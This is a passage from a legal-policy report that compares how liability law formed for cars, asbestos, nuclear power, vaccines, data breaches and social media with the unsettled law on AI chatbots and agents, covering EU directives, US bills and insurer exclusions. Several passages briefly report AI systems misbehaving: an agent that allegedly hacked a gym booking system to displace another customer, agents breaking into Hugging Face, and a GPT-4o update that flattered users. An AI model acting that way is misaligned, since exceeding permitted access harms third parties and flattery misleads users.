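Businesses have also lost cases over false statements by their own AI systems. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. A German court has since held Google liable for its AI search summaries, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who are affiliated with the centre, welcome the ruling because they think letting companies blame faulty AI would reward bad behaviour. American courts may not follow,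 since European law gives online services less protection than Section 230 does. But the German case suggests that a claim can move quickly when the AI's statement is itself the injury and nobody has to prove how it affected a user's mind.

### The lags so far

| Event | Year | Years from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First defamation suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's output (*Walters*) | 2023 | 1 |
| First wrongful death suit over a chatbot (*Garcia*) | 2024 | 2 |
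| Provisional threshold ruling (*Garcia*) | 2025 | 3 |
| Material payout for copyright infringement (Anthropic) | 2025 | 3 |
| First suit by a state against OpenAI (Florida) | 2026 | 4 |
| Appeals court ruling that lets injured users sue | None known by December 2026 | More than 4 |
| Material payout for a personal injury | None known by December 2026 | More than 4 |
| Settled law | Not by December 2026 | More than 4 |

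## Statutes that fix or limit liability, from nuclear power to AI

A legislature can decide who pays for a technology's injuries without waiting for an injury, a lawsuit and an appeal. Congress set liability rules for nuclear accidents in September 1957, about three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power station began supplying electricity. Asbestos workers, by contrast, waited 73 years for the court ruling in *Borel*. But most of the fastest statutes limited how much companies could owe, and a legislature can debate a liability law for years and pass nothing.

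### Nuclear power

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors, but neither the electricity companies nor their suppliers wanted to pay for an accident. A March 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. Westinghouse, a leading reactor maker, told Congress that it could not risk its finances on such projects.

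The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required the operator of each large reactor to buy all the private insurance it could get, and the government promised up to $500 million more. The operator and its suppliers together could owe no more than the total, $560 million, for one accident. In the study's worst case, that would have covered 8% of the property damage and left nothing for the deaths. Since 1966, in exchange for the cap, operators have had to give up most defences after a serious accident, so victims do not need to prove carelessness.

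In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with an industry pool. Each large plant now carries $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of the country's roughly 95 reactors split the rest equally, with each reactor's share limited to about $166 million in total and about $25 million a year. After a $10 billion accident, insurance would pay $500 million and each reactor's owner would owe $100 million, spread over four years. Together, the insurance and the pool total about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide anything beyond that.

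Operators owe the pool equal shares, so a careless operator owes no more than a careful one, but each has a financial reason to want the others to be careful. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute to inspect its members' plants, although fear of stricter regulation was probably at least as strong a motive as the shared liability.

Victims still had to prove causation under the Act. Insurers paid families' evacuation costs within days of the accident, but about 2,000 residents who blamed later illnesses on radiation had to prove the connection in court. A federal judge ruled against them in 1996, and the litigation continued into the 2000s.

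### Vaccines and small aircraft

American children had been getting a combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough for decades before many parents sued over it. In 1982 a television documentary linked the vaccine to brain damage. Manufacturers faced nine suits between 1978 and 1981 and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

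Congress responded in 1986 with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. People who believe that a covered vaccine injured them must first apply to a federal fund, which began taking claims in 1988. A tax on vaccines, currently 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented, pays for the fund. Applicants do not have to prove a defect or carelessness. They also do not have to prove causation if an official table lists their injury and it began soon enough after the injection. For example, a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a measles vaccination qualifies unless the government proves another cause. Applicants with other injuries must prove causation.

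The fund has paid more than $5 billion. It caps compensation for pain and suffering at $250,000, a limit set in 1986. Applicants can reject the fund's decision and sue, but the Act restricts what they can sue over. The Supreme Court took until *Bruesewitz*, 25 years after the Act passed, to settle that they cannot sue over a vaccine's design. A statute can therefore settle most claims quickly but leave an important one in doubt for decades.

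In 1994 Congress barred most suits against makers of small aircraft over accidents that happen more than 18 years after a plane's first delivery. Cessna had stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986, blaming the cost of lawsuits, and resumed production after the law passed.

### What prompted Congress to act

The table adds three more laws for comparison. The waits run from the event in the second column, not from the technology's deployment.

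| Law | What prompted it | Wait | Effect on liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act (1957) | Private companies could now own reactors, but wanted protection | 3 years | Capped it |
| Swine flu vaccination law (1976) | Insurers refused to cover vaccine makers | About 2 months | Moved it to the government |
| Vaccine injury act (1986) | Lawsuits surged and manufacturers left the market | About 4 years | Replaced most of it with a fund |
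| Oil Pollution Act (1990) | The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | 17 months | Expanded it |
| Small aircraft law (1994) | Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes | 8 years | Ended it for older planes |
| Airline law (September 2001) | The attacks of 11 September; insurers cut their cover | 11 days | Capped it and created a fund |

Congress acted fastest when insurers withdrew and an activity it wanted to continue was about to stop. Manufacturers also had an advantage over victims in lobbying, because they were few, organised and able to say exactly what they needed. Future victims of a nuclear accident, for example, could not form a lobby in 1957. Of these six laws, only the Oil Pollution Act mainly expanded liability.

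These examples include only laws that passed, so they make legislatures look faster than they usually are. After decades of asbestos suits and dozens of bankruptcies, the Senate considered a $140 billion compensation fund in 2006 and blocked it. Insurers, manufacturers, unions and plaintiffs' lawyers could not agree on who would pay and how much. No-fault car insurance, which also had powerful opponents, became law 39 years after it was proposed.

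### The European directives

The European Union has gone further than the United States in writing liability rules for AI. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive that made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products but left it unclear whether software was a product. The European Commission proposed the replacement in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament and member governments adopted it in October 2024, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a little over four years after the proposal.

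The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but exempts free, open-source software developed outside any business. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and the loss of personal data files. A developer also remains liable for defects caused after the sale by its own updates or by its failure to provide a necessary security update.

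The directive's rules on evidence may matter more than its definition of a product. Courts in much of Europe rarely order a company to hand over internal documents. Under the directive, a victim who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

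A further presumption covers complex products. Suppose a home medical program recommends ten times the right dose, and even experts cannot work out why. If the victim shows that a defect probably exists but would find it excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume the defect. A similar presumption applies to causation. The company that built the system can rebut any of these presumptions, but it then bears the burden of explaining the system.

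The directive leaves unclear whether developers are liable for a chatbot's harmful answers. Its preamble excludes pure information, such as the content of digital files, from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that bad advice in a column did not make a newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is information too, while the victim could reply that the software that produced it is defective. The Court cannot settle this until someone injured by a new product sues and a national court refers the question.

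Each member state must also write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. The cabinet of Germany, the largest member state, approved a bill only in December 2025, and France missed the deadline for the 1985 directive by almost ten years. If a state is late, victims generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, though they may be able to claim damages from the state. Older products stay under the old rules, but an AI model that its developer substantially modifies after the 2026 deadline counts as new.

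The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, on the same day in 2022, for claims that depend on fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and to prove that a careless act had caused an AI system's harmful output. Unlike the product directive, it could have helped businesses, as well as job applicants whom an AI system had unlawfully rejected. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Industry groups and several governments had argued that it duplicated other laws, while some members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of giving in to industry.

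The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have revived the argument. If an agent damages a company's servers during testing, the company would get little from the product directive, which compensates only natural persons and covers only products that have been supplied. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses calls by members of parliament for new liability rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said that the EU's AI Act is enough. But the AI Act works mainly through obligations and fines, and gives victims no right to compensation.

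### American bills that would expand liability

In the United States, the most direct AI liability statute in force is California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't create a new right to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports an Australian incident in which a man asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. If AB 316 applied, neither the man nor the developer could escape liability just by blaming the agent, though both could still argue that they had taken reasonable care.

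A Rhode Island bill would have gone further. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), it would have let injured people who were not users sue an AI's developer if the same conduct by a human would have been negligent or intentional. Courts would also have presumed that the AI had whatever state of mind the claim required. Developers could therefore have been liable even when they had been careful.

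The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle more questions than any other bill. It classifies AI systems as products, so judges would no longer have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue developers in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. Contract terms that waive these rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. If a victim could not get compensation from the developer, for instance because it was insolvent, the company that deployed the system could have to pay instead.

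The Act, which has not become law, would apply to any suit filed after it passed, even if the injury came earlier. Victims would have four years to sue from the time they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. This would help families who have not yet sued over a death in 2025, but not those whose suits are already under way. Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation, and developers could still argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

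Support for federal liability rules grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 September 2026, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for AI makers and users (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). The law professor Paul Ohm told them that criminal statutes are hard to apply because they usually require proof of human intent. He urged them to consider strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), and said there would otherwise be "a lot of confusing case law". Most other Republicans on the panel worried more about falling behind China (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

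By the next day Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Roll Call describes the bill as covering reckless design and deployment. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a test that sounds closer to negligence. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that an agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. The difference matters because recklessness is much harder to prove.

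A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers of agents that harm them (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, combines liability with regulation. In their November outline, the sponsors promised civil penalties and left states free to adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The full draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). That provision would more clearly help a company in Hugging Face's position than the family of a ChatGPT user. Most of the draft's measures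 would not take effect until 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in June 2027, those measures would begin in December 2028, six years after ChatGPT's release.

### Efforts to preempt state AI law

While some members of Congress tried to expand liability, others tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

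Later proposals were generally narrower. In June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed to preempt state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have displaced state rules only on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and left general law in place (*Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*). The laws it would have displaced, in California, New York and Illinois, cover topics such as safety frameworks rather than compensation for victims (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Displacing them would not have stopped an ordinary negligence suit.

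Some proposals combined liability with preemption of state laws. A Senate draft reported in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). That month, consumer and AI safety groups asked senators to preserve the states' right to go further, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). In October, Anthropic was circulating its own draft, which would preempt some state AI laws (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*). The company said the draft contained sensible policies it had advocated since June. Hashim (2026) called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*.

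By December, federal preemption of state AI laws had lost ground. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three main bills on advanced AI (the SAFE AI Act, a revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act) would override stronger state laws. All three bills are still proposals.

The wording of any future preemption clause will greatly affect whether injured people can sue. The medical device clause did not mention lawsuits, but in *Riegel* the Supreme Court read it to bar many of them. Even a sentence preserving ordinary lawsuits may not protect them, since the federal car safety law had one and the Court still barred the airbag suit in *Geier*. A statute like AB 316 is more vulnerable to preemption than general negligence law because it singles out AI.

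### Which measures would shorten the wait

| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 | Likely effect on the wait |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December | Shortens it in Europe |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | None |
| California's AB 316 | In force | Shortens it slightly |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in 2025; not law | Would shorten it most for injured users |
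| Hawley and Murphy's bill on AI agents | Introduced in 2026; not law | Would shorten it for hacking victims |
| CLAIM Act and SAFE AI Act | Drafts | Would shorten it for third parties |
| Preemption of state AI regulation | Proposed repeatedly; not law | Little, if ordinary lawsuits survive |
| Preemption that reaches ordinary lawsuits | Not in the three main bills | Would lengthen it or end the claims |

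The European directive is the only measure here that both creates broad new rights and has a fixed starting date. But European courts usually award much less than American juries, so a developer could lose several cases there without much financial harm. The AI LEAD Act would probably affect developers more, because it would allow federal product liability claims in American courts.

Immunity for developers would also settle the law quickly, but in their favour. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a version where a company earns immunity by submitting to audits and disclosing more about its systems. California's proposed SB 813 followed this model by offering a liability shield to developers that met third-party safety standards. Victims' protection would then depend on how good those standards were.

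Congress has not yet faced the pressures that produced its fastest liability laws. The Hugging Face break-in prompted hearings and bills, but it killed nobody and did far less visible damage than the *Exxon Valdez* spill. AI companies are asking for uniform federal rules, but unlike the vaccine makers who left the market, they have kept releasing models without them. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control the next Congress, which makes broad preemption less likely, but a bill that expands liability would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

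## The lags compared and explained

None of the pending American bills would settle AI liability soon, so courts will probably make most of the law. The table shows how long courts took to do this for earlier technologies. Where a cell gives two lags, the first is measured from the early deployment date and the second from the late one. "More than" marks a censored case.

| | Cars | Asbestos | Medical implants | Data breaches | Social media | AI chatbots |
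|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment date | 1896 or 1908 | 1880 or 1900 | 1960 or 1971 | 1995 or 2003 | 2004 or 2010 | 2022 |
| First suit | By 1900 | About 1930 | By 1975 | 2000s | By 2008 | 2023 |
| Threshold ruling | 1916 | 1973 | Not needed | 2015 | 2021 | 2025 (provisional) |
| Material payout | None found | 1988 | 1987 | 2019 | 2026 | None for an injury |
| Settled law | About 1985 | About 1985 | 2008 | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet |
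| **Years between** | | | | | | |
| Deployment to threshold | 20 or 8 | 93 or 73 | None | 20 or 12 | 17 or 11 | 3 |
| Deployment to payout | | 108 or 88 | 27 or 16 | 24 or 16 | 22 or 16 | More than 4 |
| Threshold to payout | | 15 | | 4 | 5 | More than 1 |
| Threshold to settled law | 69 | 12 | | More than 11 | More than 5 | More than 1 |

The first car suit was against a driver, but the other dates for cars concern manufacturers. For implants, 1960 is when companies began selling implantable pacemakers, and 1971 is when the Dalkon Shield was launched. Patients could already sue under ordinary product liability law, so they needed no threshold ruling. The law settled in 2008, largely in the manufacturers' favour.

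Asbestos is the only reason that the wait for a threshold ruling varies by decades while the wait from that ruling to a material payout varies only by years. Without asbestos, the longest wait for a threshold ruling is 12 years from the late dates or 20 from the early ones. The data on the wait from ruling to payout come from only three cases, and that wait is a poor guide to when the law will settle. Carmakers' liability took 69 years to settle after *MacPherson*, and the law on data breaches and social media is still unsettled.

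Implants, data breaches and social media each took 16 years to produce a material payout, counting from the late dates. The exact match is a coincidence, since the early dates give 27, 24 and 22 years. Still, the three waits for a payout are much closer to one another than the waits for settled law.

### Gifford's model

Gifford theorizes that a new technology ends up under negligence, strict liability or a no-fault system with limited payments depending on how often it injures people, how badly it injures them, how hard it is for victims to prove their claims, and how useful it seems to society.

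The first three factors determine how much an industry pays. Suppose a new machine injures 1,000 people a year, a quarter of them can prove carelessness, and the average award is $40,000. The industry pays $10 million a year. If victims no longer have to prove carelessness, it pays $40 million. Limiting each payment to $10,000 brings the total back to $10 million, which helps explain why industries sometimes accept no-fault systems.

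More frequent or more severe injuries can push the law towards or away from requiring fault, because they increase both sympathy for victims and the burden on a useful industry. Difficulty of proof favours dropping the fault requirement, which tends to lead to strict liability if claims are large and to no-fault compensation if they are small relative to the trouble of proving them. Social utility usually favours keeping the requirement.

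Railways and factories show how much depends on the weighing. Both severely injured many people, and fault was often hard to prove. Nineteenth-century courts moved from strict liability to negligence, which Gifford attributes largely to their belief that railways were useful. A few decades later, legislatures gave factory workers no-fault compensation. Many employers supported this because they feared courts were about to abolish a rule that barred workers from suing their employer over a colleague's carelessness.

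The table applies the model to the technologies in this comparison. The scores are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Technology | Frequency | Severity | Difficulty of proof | Social utility | Form the model favours | Form that emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (drivers) | High | Mostly low | High for the sums involved | High | No-fault | No-fault in some states, formula settlements elsewhere |
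| Cars (manufacturers) | Moderate | High | High | High | Strict liability, with limits | Strict for manufacturing defects, close to negligence for designs |
| Asbestos | High | High | High | High, then low | Strict liability | Strict liability, then trusts that pay by formula |
| Approved implants | Low | High | High | High | Unclear | Near-immunity |
| Data breaches | Very high | Low | High | High | No-fault | Negligence, where courts allow suits |
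| Social media | Disputed | Mostly low, sometimes fatal | High | Disputed | Unclear | Immunity, then negligence |
| AI chatbots | Few suits so far | High in those suits | High | High | Unclear | Undecided |

The model fits cars well, but Gifford built it partly from their history. Data breaches are a fairer test, and the model mostly fails it. It predicts that millions of small losses that are hard to prove will lead to small automatic payments. California's statutory damages come closest, but victims must still show that the company's security was unreasonable.

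The model also has no place for immunity. Congress protected websites through Section 230 in 1996, before social media had injured anyone. Attributing this to the high value Congress placed on websites would weaken the model, because if social utility can outweigh the other factors whenever lawmakers choose, the model can explain almost any result afterwards but predict few in advance. Gifford himself calls the weighing "inherently a political choice". The model also covers only the form of liability, not how long courts take to reach it.

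Gifford expects self-driving cars to lead to something like workers' compensation. Crashes would become rarer but perhaps more severe, and victims would have to work out from computer code whether a car, its software or the road system had failed. Victims could face the same difficulty when several AI agents interact. It matters less in the current chatbot suits, where the families know which company's product was involved.

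### How early cases shape later ones

Graham's 2012 article on frightened horses and autonomous vehicles is about how courts reach a rule. It identifies five recurring themes, most of which reappear in *A Look at the Legal Environment for Driverless Vehicles* (2016), a National Academies report he co-wrote.

The earliest cases are often odd but leave lasting rules. According to the National Academies, the first published decision in an injury suit over a car dates from 1900 and involved a horse frightened by a steam carriage. The judge refused to call the machine a nuisance merely because horses were not used to it. A higher court reversed the decision in 1901, but the view that a car is an ordinary vehicle persisted.

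Courts also draw analogies from what a technology looks like. In 1822 a New York court made a balloonist pay for the damage when a crowd trampled the garden he had landed in. A century later, lawyers cited the case to argue for strict liability when aircraft damage property on the ground. Both craft fly, but a pilot can choose where to land much more easily than a balloonist.

Graham's third theme is that a technology's risks are hard to separate from its benefits. If a driverless car swerves to avoid a group of children and hits a cyclist, the jury sees the injured cyclist but not the children who escaped injury. It may hold the manufacturer liable even though swerving was better than the alternatives.

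Early users and victims also tend to recover less in damages than later ones. Jurors may think that anyone who tries an experimental device accepts the danger, and the maker can argue that nobody knew of the danger yet. When a man died after police used a Taser on him, his family sued the manufacturer. A federal appeals court ruled for the company in 2012 because the company could not have known of the alleged risk, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, when it made the weapon. Someone injured by a later model could cite research published in the meantime.

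Finally, people bring few claims while they are unsure whether they can win. The National Academies therefore expected only a modest number of early suits over driverless features, with many plaintiffs blaming the person who switched the system on. *Benavides*, the 2025 Autopilot verdict, partly fits this prediction, since the jury put most of the blame on the driver. Chatbots fit the pattern less well, because suits against OpenAI multiplied within a few years of ChatGPT's release.

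Odd early cases may be the theme that matters most for AI. Many of the first injury suits concern suicides, which raise unusual questions about voluntary acts and psychological dependence. Later suits may concern agents that break into computers or spend a user's money. If courts decide the suicide cases by asking how much a chatbot influenced someone's mind, their rulings may be a poor guide for cases about agents that act without persuading anyone.

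### What lengthens each wait

Latency and immunity mainly delay the threshold ruling. Asbestos had been in wide use for 64 years when Selikoff published his first major study of insulators, and *Borel* followed nine years later. Once strong evidence existed, courts were not much slower with asbestos than with data breaches or social media. Latency is unlikely to delay the current chatbot suits much, because the alleged injuries followed within months or a few years of use.

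Among the technologies compared here, immunity mattered most for social media. According to *Cyber Torts*, federal statutes severely restricted traditional common-law remedies for some online wrongs, especially those involving third-party content. The privity rule similarly restricted injured drivers' remedies, although judges rather than legislators created it. Neither latency nor immunity explains the lag for data breaches, where courts disagreed about whether the victims had suffered an injury at all.

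Internal documents seem to matter more for the size of payouts than for whether courts allow claims. *Borel* relied on published articles, and *Lemmon* came before Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook. But proof that executives knew of a danger can persuade jurors to award punitive damages.

State attorneys general took part in the Equifax and Meta settlements, whereas the first material payouts over asbestos and the Dalkon Shield came through bankruptcy. Suits by states can bring payouts sooner, but they don't settle the law any faster.

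Specialised plaintiffs' lawyers seem able to shorten both waits, judging by the mass filings over asbestos and the quick move from social media suits to chatbot suits. Gifford treats the first specialised injury lawyers, who appeared in the nineteenth century, as a result of technological change rather than a separate cause of new law. Asbestos fits that account, since mass injuries led to the creation of mass-claim firms, but in the chatbot cases the lawyers were ready before the injuries occurred.

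### Whether the law has become faster

The wait from late deployment date to threshold ruling, in order of deployment, was 73 years for asbestos, 8 for cars, zero for implants, 12 for data breaches, 11 for social media and 3 for AI. Only the asbestos and AI figures suggest that the law is speeding up, and both are weak evidence, because asbestos diseases take a long time to appear, which lengthened that wait, and the AI date is still provisional. Measured from the same deployment dates, the wait for a material payout has not shortened since 1971.

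Liability law could plausibly form somewhat faster for later technologies, because courts rarely restore a barrier to lawsuits once they have removed it. Implant patients did not have to defeat the privity rule again, and families suing OpenAI can use arguments that took social media plaintiffs years to develop.

The choice of cases exaggerates the effect, though. The comparison includes data breaches, social media and AI because people are already suing over them. It cannot include a technology from the same years whose victims will first reach court in 2050. If ten technologies were deployed in 2010, with waits of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 years, only the three shortest waits would have ended by 2026. Those three average 10 years, compared with 27.5 for all ten.

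A similar bias affects the older cases. Legal historians know the car and asbestos cases well because the victims eventually won and changed the law. Technologies whose makers escaped liability produced fewer famous decisions, so the comparison may understate how long liability law can take to form, or how often it never forms.

The table has no separate column for makers of insecure software, and adding one would make recent law look much slower. Gifford cites a 2008 survey that found no reported decision holding a software vendor strictly liable, and software makers have remained close to immune since.

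### Whether tort law adapts in time

Scholars have long disagreed about whether ordinary tort law can cope with new technologies. Webb, writing about self-driving cars in the Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, describes optimists who point to tort law's record since the Industrial Revolution and pessimists who expect it to fail. Peck, an optimist, argues in *The Coming Connected-Products Liability Revolution* that technology changes tort law faster than any other area of law.

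In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) applies the optimistic view to AI in detail. She thinks courts can handle misuse and malfunctions with existing rules. The harder cases are alignment failures, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those people gave it. Like some other scholars, Lior thinks it is enough that developers can foresee the general kind of harm, since they know about alignment failures and release their systems anyway.

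Lior would also use market share liability, which California's supreme court adopted in 1980 for women injured by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so each manufacturer owed damages in proportion to its sales. A company with 30% of the market would pay $30,000 of a $100,000 loss. Lior concedes that courts have been reluctant to extend this rule beyond DES, partly because it suits nearly identical products. The rule also seems unnecessary where chat records identify the developer.

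Lior's proposal for AI agents is more useful. Employers are liable for what employees do in the course of their work, but not for what they do on private errands. Lior argues that an AI agent has no private errands, so whoever controls it should always be liable, and if several parties control it, they should be jointly liable. This would help victims who cannot tell whether the developer or the user was at fault, though courts would have to extend a rule made for human employees to software.

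Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, agrees that general rules on harm, fraud and contract are adequate, and goes further by warning against new statutes. In his account, people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then regulate it. He argues that legislators cannot know how the technology will develop, and that large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He concludes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

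*Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* argues that accidents involving driverless vehicles will need a new legal regime to replace negligence and product defect law. Others doubt that tort law protected people online. Horvitz & Levy's *New law review article* (2012) quotes Michael Rustad's finding that no consumer won punitive damages in a decade of internet litigation. This is limited evidence that tort law failed, because consumers can receive ordinary compensation without punitive damages.

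The history of these technologies gives Dickinson's argument mixed support. Section 230, a statute written for one technology, probably delayed social media liability by years. But general rules on privity, economic loss and standing also blocked claims by injured drivers and breach victims for years or decades. Statutes sometimes helped victims. Notification laws helped breach victims learn whom to sue, and workers' compensation paid people who could not recover under negligence law.

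The optimists are right that courts seldom need a wholly new body of law, but courts can still adapt too late to help the people harmed. In *Borel*, the court applied old doctrines skilfully, yet the decision came too late for most of the workers. Lior acknowledges an "adjustment period" and suggests that liability insurance could compensate victims and encourage caution until courts decide. That would help only if insurers will cover AI risks they cannot yet measure and companies buy the cover before courts make them liable.

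## How liability has changed AI companies' conduct so far

AI developers began to change their chatbots within weeks of the first injury suits, before any court had decided whether users could win. It is hard to tell whether fear of liability caused the changes, because reporters, regulators and legislators were also pressing the companies during those months.

### Changes to chatbots

| Date | Change | Injury suits shortly before | Other pressure |
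|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI gives teenagers a more restricted model | *Garcia*, seven weeks earlier; a Texas suit, days earlier | Press coverage; a Texas investigation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o too flattering | None | Users' complaints |
| August 2025 | Meta limits what its chatbots discuss with teenagers | None over its chatbots | A Reuters exposé; a senator's inquiry |
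| September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raine suit, five weeks earlier | Attorneys general; an FTC inquiry |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Several families' suits | A new California law; a Senate bill; the FTC inquiry |
| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Seven suits, three months earlier | Nearly all users had moved to newer models |

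OpenAI's parental controls are the best evidence that liability changed a company's conduct. OpenAI promised them on 26 August 2025, the day Adam Raine's parents sued, and launched them on 29 September. Parents can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable to their child and receive an alert if the system detects acute distress. The FTC's inquiry cannot explain the promise, because it opened only on 11 September. But OpenAI may already have been working on the controls, and 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children the day before the suit.

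Character.AI's reason for ending open-ended chats for minors is less clear. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, but as a defendant it had reason not to credit the lawsuits against it. California had just passed a law on companion chatbots, but Character.AI went further than that law, which required safeguards such as suicide-prevention procedures and did not stop minors from chatting.

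Meta's new limits and OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering update show that bad publicity alone can change a company's conduct. The distinction between publicity and lawsuits is partly artificial, though, because the suits supplied much of the news. Reporters could quote Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT because his parents had put them in a public complaint. The changes of autumn 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, are the best candidates for the first constraint that liability placed on AI developers. Later changes may be even harder to attribute, because by June 2026 several states had also subpoenaed OpenAI over users' safety, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026).

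### What insurers exclude

Insurers set prices before claims arrive, so they have to estimate liability before courts settle it. Most business liability policies used to have no terms specific to AI, so they probably covered an injury involving a chatbot whenever they would have covered the same injury without one. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. If a hardware shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products and the fumes injure him, a shop with this exclusion must pay its own lawyers and any damages.

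The AI exclusions came three years after ChatGPT's release and before any injury verdict against a chatbot developer. Asbestos exclusions became standard only in the mid-1980s, more than a decade after *Borel*, and Verisk's standard exclusion for data breaches dates from 2014, eleven years after California's notification law. Insurers have probably learned from their asbestos and data breach losses to act sooner.

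Insurers' adoption of AI exclusions is still uneven. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a think tank's finding that the market was split and most insurers' wording did not mention AI. Two months later, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions cover. For example, if an employee used AI to draft a safety leaflet and an error in it injured someone, the insurer and the business could disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI.

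An exclusion shows that insurers find a risk hard to price, not necessarily that they expect large losses. One difficulty, according to Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, is that many applications may depend on the same few models. An insurer can cover 10,000 restaurants because their kitchens will not all catch fire on the same night, but if 10,000 businesses use one model, a single flaw could produce 10,000 claims at once.

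Some insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from malfunctioning chatbots in 2025. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower.

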